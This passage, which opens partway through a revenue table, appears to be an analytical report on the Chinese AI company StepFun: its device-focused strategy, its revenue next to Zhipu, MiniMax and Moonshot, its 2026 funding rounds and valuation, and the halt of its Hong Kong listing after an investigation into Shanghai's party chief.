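| Zhipu | Companies and government bodies | 312 million yuan (2024); 191 million (first half of 2025) | 2.36 billion yuan (first half of 2025) | – | Audited accounts |
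| MiniMax | Consumers, many of them abroad | $30.5 million (2024) | Training and promotion alone cost $195 million more than revenue (2024) | 19.1 million a month (2024 average) | Audited accounts; users from the company |
| Moonshot | Kimi subscribers and API customers | – | – | 36 million a month (late 2024) | Press |
| StepFun | Phone and car makers, API customers | About 500 million yuan (2025); 1.2 billion expected (2026) | – | Nearly 20 million uses a day on devices (June 2026) | Company and press |

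*阶跃星辰冲刺港股，起底第三股的底牌与悬念* (节点财经, 2026) gives StepFun's revenue figures but does not make their source clear. If the 500 million yuan figure is right, StepFun reached only half of Jiang Daxin's 2025 target of 1 billion yuan. That revenue would still be respectable compared with the other figures in the table.

StepFun had not necessarily overtaken Zhipu. Zhipu earned only about a seventh of its 2024 revenue in the first half of that year, perhaps because companies and public bodies tend to finish projects late in the year. If 2025 followed the same pattern, Zhipu's full-year revenue would have been far more than twice the 191 million it earned in the first half.

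It is also unclear how much of StepFun's revenue comes from devices. Requests from agents on devices grew by nearly 170% over the last three quarters of 2025, while use of its general API grew nearly twentyfold in a year, though possibly from a very low base. Even so, StepFun's fastest growth seems to be in the same business as Zhipu's cloud service and Moonshot's API, where prices have fallen furthest.

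### Why StepFun wants to be inside phones and cars

StepFun calls its plan "AI + terminals", and 节点财经 explains the reasoning behind it. A developer who uses a model through an API can easily switch to a cheaper one, so a company that sells only API access has to keep cutting its price. Switching is harder for a phone maker, which has to fit the new model to the phone's chip and battery, connect it to the microphone, camera and apps, and test it in noisy places and on weak networks. 市象 adds that models improve every month, while fitting one to a device can take years. StepFun therefore expects steadier income from devices than from API access.

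The plan suits StepFun's strengths. People mostly talk to a car, and often to a phone, and StepFun has worked on speech since its early days. StepAudio 3 Realtime, its model for live conversation, came first in Artificial Analysis' tests of conversation and spoken reasoning. StepFun also makes Step Edge, a series of small models that run on the device itself. It hopes to supply wearable devices and robots later.

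Besides Oppo and Honor, StepFun's phone partners now include ZTE and its Nubia brand. In cars, StepFun works with Geely and with Qianli Technology, whose chairman, Yin Qi, also chairs StepFun. The three companies developed Super Eva, an assistant that can interpret a vague request, plan a route and operate the car's systems. Several Geely models already have it. Cars will add fewer devices than phones, at least for now. Qianli aims to have its driver-assistance system in 1 million to 1.3 million cars by the end of 2026.

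StepFun says its models are on more than 42 million devices. Both 节点财经 in June and 市象 in September gave this figure, along with nearly 20 million uses a day, so either StepFun had not updated its numbers or growth had been slow. That is about one use a day for every two devices. The device total is far below the 300 million that ByteDance claimed for Doubao in 2024. Even if all of StepFun's 2025 revenue had come from devices, it would have earned only about 12 yuan, or less than $2, per device.

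The argument about switching costs is reasonable, but it applies best to models that run on the device. If a phone sends its requests to StepFun's servers, the phone maker can redirect many of them to another supplier with a software update. Phone makers also release new phones every year and can reconsider their supplier for each one.

Phone owners probably wouldn't object, since few of them know StepFun. Its app was outside the top ten AI apps in China in March 2026, according to QuestMobile figures that 节点财经 cites. The top three were Doubao, Alibaba's Qwen and DeepSeek. 节点财经 argues that chatbot users are worth little and that the main contest has moved to coding. That is a fair point about revenue, but a popular app would give StepFun some bargaining power with phone makers and a way to reach users without them.

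StepFun also depends on a few partners, so losing one large phone maker would hurt it much more than losing one API customer. 节点财经 asks whether StepFun can find other partners as closely tied to it as Geely.

In July 2026 StepFun introduced a phone, the STEPX Neo, along with Step AOS and Amoo. On its own phone, StepFun can decide how deeply to integrate its models without needing a manufacturer's agreement. But the phone may also compete with those of Oppo, Honor and ZTE, which might then hesitate to share their plans with StepFun or give its models a central place in their products. StepFun would have to sell many phones to make up for losing any of the three. The 42 million figure predates the launch, so it doesn't indicate how well the phone has sold.

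## What do investors and analysts expect of StepFun, and why did its listing stop?

Investors put more than 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) into StepFun in the first five months of 2026. In June, some of them proposed valuing it at up to $12 billion for a listing in Hong Kong. On 4 December, Reuters reported that StepFun had halted its plans to list after China's anti-corruption agency began investigating Chen Jining, the Communist Party chief of Shanghai. Shanghai's main state investment company is one of StepFun's backers.

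### Two large funding rounds

StepFun announced the first round, of more than 5 billion yuan ($717 million), on 26 January. Liu noted in *StepFun Raises $717 Million, Outpacing Newly Listed AI Rivals* (2026) that this was more than either Zhipu or MiniMax had raised by listing in Hong Kong earlier that month. Zhipu had raised $535 million and MiniMax about $590 million. StepFun's new investors included China Life, a state-owned insurer, and funds linked to Shanghai's Xuhui district and to Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, the city's main state investor. Tencent increased its stake.

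Yin Qi became chairman at the same time. He had co-founded Megvii, a facial recognition company and one of the four "AI dragons", and he also chaired Qianli, StepFun's partner in cars. Yin took charge of strategy, especially the plan to sell models for devices, while Jiang Daxin stayed on as chief executive. According to 节点财经, Yin had helped to start StepFun in 2023.

Within a month StepFun was considering a Hong Kong listing that could raise up to $500 million, according to a Bloomberg report cited in CnTechPost's *Chinese AI startup StepFun reportedly plans Hong Kong IPO* (2026). The Chinese magazine Caijing reported that StepFun wanted to raise another 2 to 3 billion yuan from private investors first, at a valuation of up to $6 billion.

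In May, StepFun was about to complete a funding round of almost $2.5 billion (about 17 billion yuan), according to a source cited in *StepFun to Raise Nearly USD2.5 Billion* (Lv, 2026). That is roughly six to eight times the amount Caijing had mentioned. The investors included the phone maker ZTE, the image-sensor maker OmniVision, and Huaqin and Longcheer, which design and build phones for other brands. Tencent invested for the third time. Hong Kong's state investor, the Hong Kong Investment Corporation, also joined, and the Taiwanese financial site 鉅亨網 described this as its first direct investment in a company that makes general-purpose models.

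StepFun also had to change its legal form. It had an offshore structure involving the Cayman Islands, the kind in which investors buy shares in a foreign holding company that owns the business in China. China's securities regulator said in March that it had told some companies with offshore structures to unwind them before listing. StepFun decided to do so partly because it had so much state money, according to a Reuters report carried in The Standard's *Chinese AI startup StepFun to unwind offshore structure*. In late April it became a mainland joint-stock company, as The Standard's *Stepfun Chinas AI Six Tigers finishes new US25b funding round* reported. It could then offer its own shares directly to investors in Hong Kong, though it would still need clearance from the Chinese regulator.

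### Did StepFun ever file?

On 8 June, the Wall Street Journal reported that StepFun might apply to list on the Hong Kong exchange that day. Its main investors had proposed a valuation of up to $12 billion, but one source said the figure could change. StepFun did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to 智东西's *曝阶跃星辰或周一启动港股IPO！估值破800亿元* (2026).

No later report confirms that StepFun filed. It may have done so confidentially, as Moonshot reportedly did in September, but it probably did not file at all. When Reuters described the halt in December, it mentioned only StepFun's preparations, whereas it cited a Bloomberg report of a confidential filing by Infinigence, a Shanghai company that halted its listing at the same time. StepFun certainly never published a prospectus, which would have given anyone trying to value the company audited accounts.

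StepFun may have delayed the filing because it was reorganising. In August it was reportedly moving its phone business into a separate company and keeping the models in the original one, according to TechNode's *StepFun Reportedly Separates Its Model and Agent-Device Businesses* (2026). StepFun had not confirmed the plan. A split would change what shareholders were buying, and the company would have to prepare its accounts to reflect that. The split might also reassure phone makers that buy StepFun's models and don't want to fund a competitor.

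### What would $12 billion have meant?

At June's exchange rate, $12 billion was about 81 billion yuan, roughly 160 times StepFun's reported revenue for 2025 and 68 times its forecast for 2026. 凤凰网科技's *阶跃星辰被曝最快今日提交港股IPO申请，估值最高120亿美元* (2026) repeats both revenue figures.

A price of 81 billion yuan makes sense only if investors expect very fast growth for several years. Under the 2026 forecast, revenue would grow 2.4-fold in a year. If StepFun kept up that pace through 2029, its revenue that year would be about 16.6 billion yuan, and the price would be about five times that. This multiple would be fairly ordinary for a growing software company, but few companies grow that fast for so many years.

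Zhipu was far more expensive relative to its revenue. On 10 June, 节点财经 put its market value at nearly HK$500 billion, or about 430 billion yuan. That was about 940 times its revenue for the year to June 2025, which was 458 million yuan (267 million in the second half of 2024 and 191 million in the first half of 2025). The revenue figure was a year older than the market value, but even if revenue had tripled in the meantime, the multiple would still have been above 300, nearly twice StepFun's.

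Investors in StepFun were therefore asking for a large discount to Zhipu's price. Some discount was reasonable, since Zhipu's price may not have been a reliable guide. Early investors in Zhipu and MiniMax could not sell until July (杨, 2026, *消息称阶跃星辰最快周一申请赴港 IPO，估值或达 120 亿美元*), so relatively few shares were changing hands.

| Company | Value in early 2026 | Value in mid-2026 | Position on listing |
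|---|---|---|---|
| StepFun | Up to $6 billion (February, proposed) | Up to $12 billion (June, proposed) | Halted; no confirmed filing |
| Moonshot | $10 billion (February) | $35 billion (July) | Reportedly filed confidentially in September |
| Zhipu | $11 billion (late January) | About $64 billion (June) | Listed 8 January |
| MiniMax | $15 billion (late January) | About $19 billion (June) | Listed 9 January |

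The share prices of the two listed companies, MiniMax and Zhipu, have been extremely unstable. MiniMax's shares were 353% above their listing price on 8 May, which implies a market value of about HK$235 billion. A month later it was worth just under HK$150 billion. Both stocks fell more than 10% on 15 October. On the morning of 4 December, MiniMax rose 48% and Zhipu 20%, according to 每日经济新闻's *港股MiniMax飙升48%，智谱上涨20%* (2026). A valuation of StepFun based on either company could be badly out of date within weeks.

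Moonshot is probably the better comparison, since it was also private. Its valuation rose from $4.3 billion in December 2025 to $10 billion in February. In July it raised more than $3.5 billion at a valuation of $35 billion, according to *月之暗面秘密递交港股A1上市申请* (2026), an automated news brief from DoNews. Sources told Reuters that by September investors were valuing Moonshot at $50 billion in a further round, and that it hoped to raise $3 billion by listing (*Chinese AI firm Moonshot files confidentially for Hong Kong IPO*, DealStreetAsia). Moonshot declined to comment on the filing, TechNode reported.

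Moonshot was already worth more than StepFun at the end of 2024, and by September 2026 its valuation was about four times the highest figure anyone had proposed for StepFun. In June, DeepSeek was reportedly raising nearly 50 billion yuan in its first round from outside investors, about three times the size of StepFun's round in May.

### Will StepFun last?

Kai-Fu Lee of 01.AI made the bleakest forecast, predicting in March 2025 that only DeepSeek, Alibaba and ByteDance would survive as major Chinese model developers. Twenty-one months later, Zhipu, Moonshot, MiniMax and StepFun were all still training their own models, so he was wrong at least about the timing. His reasoning, that start-ups could not earn enough to pay for pre-training, has held up better. Zhipu was still losing far more than it earned in 2025, and MiniMax lost $512 million in the first three quarters of that year. Investors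 have kept these companies going, and Lee may still be right if that funding stops.

For now, investors like the four companies partly because there are so few of them. Liu reports that market observers valued this scarcity and saw the companies as China's potential answer to OpenAI. In January, investors could buy shares in only two listed Chinese model start-ups, Zhipu and MiniMax. StepFun would have been the third in June, but since Moonshot's filing it may well be the fourth.

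StepFun's supporters also point to the companies that invested in May. 节点财经 argues that when device makers buy a stake in their own supplier, the device strategy must be working. This is decent evidence, because ZTE already used StepFun's models and knew how well they worked. But the published lists of investors omit Oppo and Honor, StepFun's two longest-standing phone partners, and don't give the size of each investment. A manufacturer might buy a small stake to secure good terms or early access to new models without being confident that StepFun will make much money.

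Doubters say StepFun came to the market late. Industry insiders quoted by 节点财经 said the same of Moonshot, but the column argues that a company's strengths matter more than its timing, and Moonshot's rising valuation supports that view. Still, delay was riskier for StepFun because it had neither a popular app nor Moonshot's reputation among developers. By the end of May, 410 companies were waiting to list in Hong Kong, up from more than 350 in January.

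Another worry is StepFun's dependence on Geely. The two companies are linked through Qianli, formerly the car and motorcycle maker Lifan. Yin Qi paid more than 2.4 billion yuan for 19.91% of Qianli in 2024 and became its chairman. Its controlling shareholder is a fund in which Geely and the city of Chongqing invested, according to Lianhe Zaobao. In 2025 Geely moved its driver-assistance teams into a Qianli business, along with a unit from Megvii, in a reorganisation involving about 3,000 people.

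Supporters compare this arrangement to Elon Musk's xAI and Tesla, with StepFun supplying the models, Qianli building them into car systems and Geely making the cars. The arrangement gives StepFun a customer that is unlikely to leave suddenly. However, Yin chairs both StepFun and one of its main partners, so outside shareholders would want to know whether the two companies charge each other fair prices. Sales to Geely are also weak evidence that StepFun could win over a carmaker without such ties.

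Yin's record at Megvii counts both for and against him. The company raised 14 billion yuan, lost 15 billion and spent five and a half years trying to list before it withdrew its application. Like StepFun, it had impressive technology and prominent backers. Yin concluded that a company should know how it will earn money before it spends heavily on research, so at StepFun he has tried to connect the models to devices from the start. The lesson is sensible, but StepFun's device revenue is still too uncertain to show that he has solved the problem.

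### Why did the listing stop?

On 24 November the anti-corruption agency announced that it was investigating Chen Jining for "suspected severe violations of discipline and law". Soon afterwards StepFun put its listing on hold, two people with knowledge of the decision told Reuters. Infinigence, which sells computing power to AI developers, also put its listing on hold.

Chen was one of the most powerful officials in China, a member of the party's Politburo whom many observers expected to contend for a seat on its highest body, the Standing Committee, in 2027. He had run Shanghai since October 2022 and made AI a central part of its economic strategy. He had also been president of Tsinghua University, and local investors called him "the headmaster" because he promoted start-ups by its graduates.

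The securities regulator is now reviewing technology investments linked to Chen, including those of the $2.2 billion Shanghai Future Industries Fund, according to Reuters' sources. The fund belongs to Shanghai State-owned Capital Investment, which has backed both StepFun and Infinigence, though it is not clear whether the money for StepFun came from this fund. By August the state investor managed 41 funds totalling more than 300 billion yuan, and its other investments included the chip designers Biren and MetaX.

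*Chinese AI Firms Halt Hong Kong IPO Plans* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Reuters had not established wrongdoing by any of the companies it named. Neither StepFun nor the regulator responded to Reuters' questions. Yin Qi's studies at Tsinghua do not show that Chen did anything for StepFun. One of Reuters' sources said that almost every AI company in Shanghai had sought Chen's support to meet investors or show its technology at industry events.

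Christopher Beddor, deputy director of China research at the consultancy Gavekal Dragonomics, told Reuters that this was basically an unavoidable risk of doing business in China. When corruption allegations bring down an official, he said, investigators look at every major project the official was involved in, and those projects at least face much stricter scrutiny. Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute argued more broadly that when leading founders, investors and politicians come from the same universities and professional circles, money may go to the wrong places, and the whole network becomes fragile once an important political tie breaks.

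StepFun might have struggled to list that autumn even without the investigation. Of the 15 companies that listed in Hong Kong between the start of September and late October, nine fell below their offer price on the first day, according to 北京商报's *港股IPO接连按下暂停键* (2026). Several others pulled out days before they were due to start trading, including 微亿智造, a maker of AI-equipped industrial robots, which postponed its listing on 25 October with three days to go. Since the start of the year, about 20 companies already listed on the mainland had also dropped plans to list themselves or a subsidiary in Hong Kong.

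The mainland market was even quieter. Its three exchanges accepted only six new applications between July and early November, down from 242 in the first half of the year, according to Yicai Global's *China's IPO Market Cools in Second Half* (2026). Part of the drop is probably seasonal, because companies hurry to apply before their year-end accounts go out of date, but Yicai also blamed falling share prices and stricter regulation.

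Still, the slump doesn't explain the halt well. Hong Kong had 119 new listings by late October, up from 76 a year earlier, and they raised almost twice as much money. Moonshot reportedly filed in September, when new shares were already doing badly. The slump also doesn't explain why two Shanghai companies with the same state investor stopped at nearly the same time, just after the investigation became public. The investigation was probably the immediate cause. The weak market and StepFun's reorganisation better explain why it still hadn't listed by late November, more than five months after the Wall Street Journal expected it to file.

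StepFun can't easily avoid the problem by listing in Shanghai instead, because the securities regulator that would have to approve the listing is also reviewing Chen's investments. In June the regulator's head, Wu Qing, did promise to support good AI model companies that wanted to list on Shanghai's STAR Market for technology firms (Xinhua, *China's securities regulator pledges to deepen reforms on STAR Market, ChiNext*, 2026). Zhipu and MiniMax were both preparing mainland listings, and StepFun already had the right legal form for one.

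The delay is unlikely to leave StepFun short of cash soon. The roughly 22 billion yuan it raised in 2026 would last more than five years if it used cash at Zhipu's early 2025 rate of 327 million yuan a month. StepFun's costs are probably higher, since it trained a much larger model in 2026 and launched a phone, but the money should still last a good while.

StepFun could find it harder to raise its next round. Reuters' sources expect the review to affect fundraising by other Shanghai technology companies, and StepFun has relied on the city's money more than its rivals have. Private investors may also hesitate to buy shares they can't soon sell on a stock exchange. Two of the sources said some of the investment delays would probably ease once Shanghai has a new party chief.
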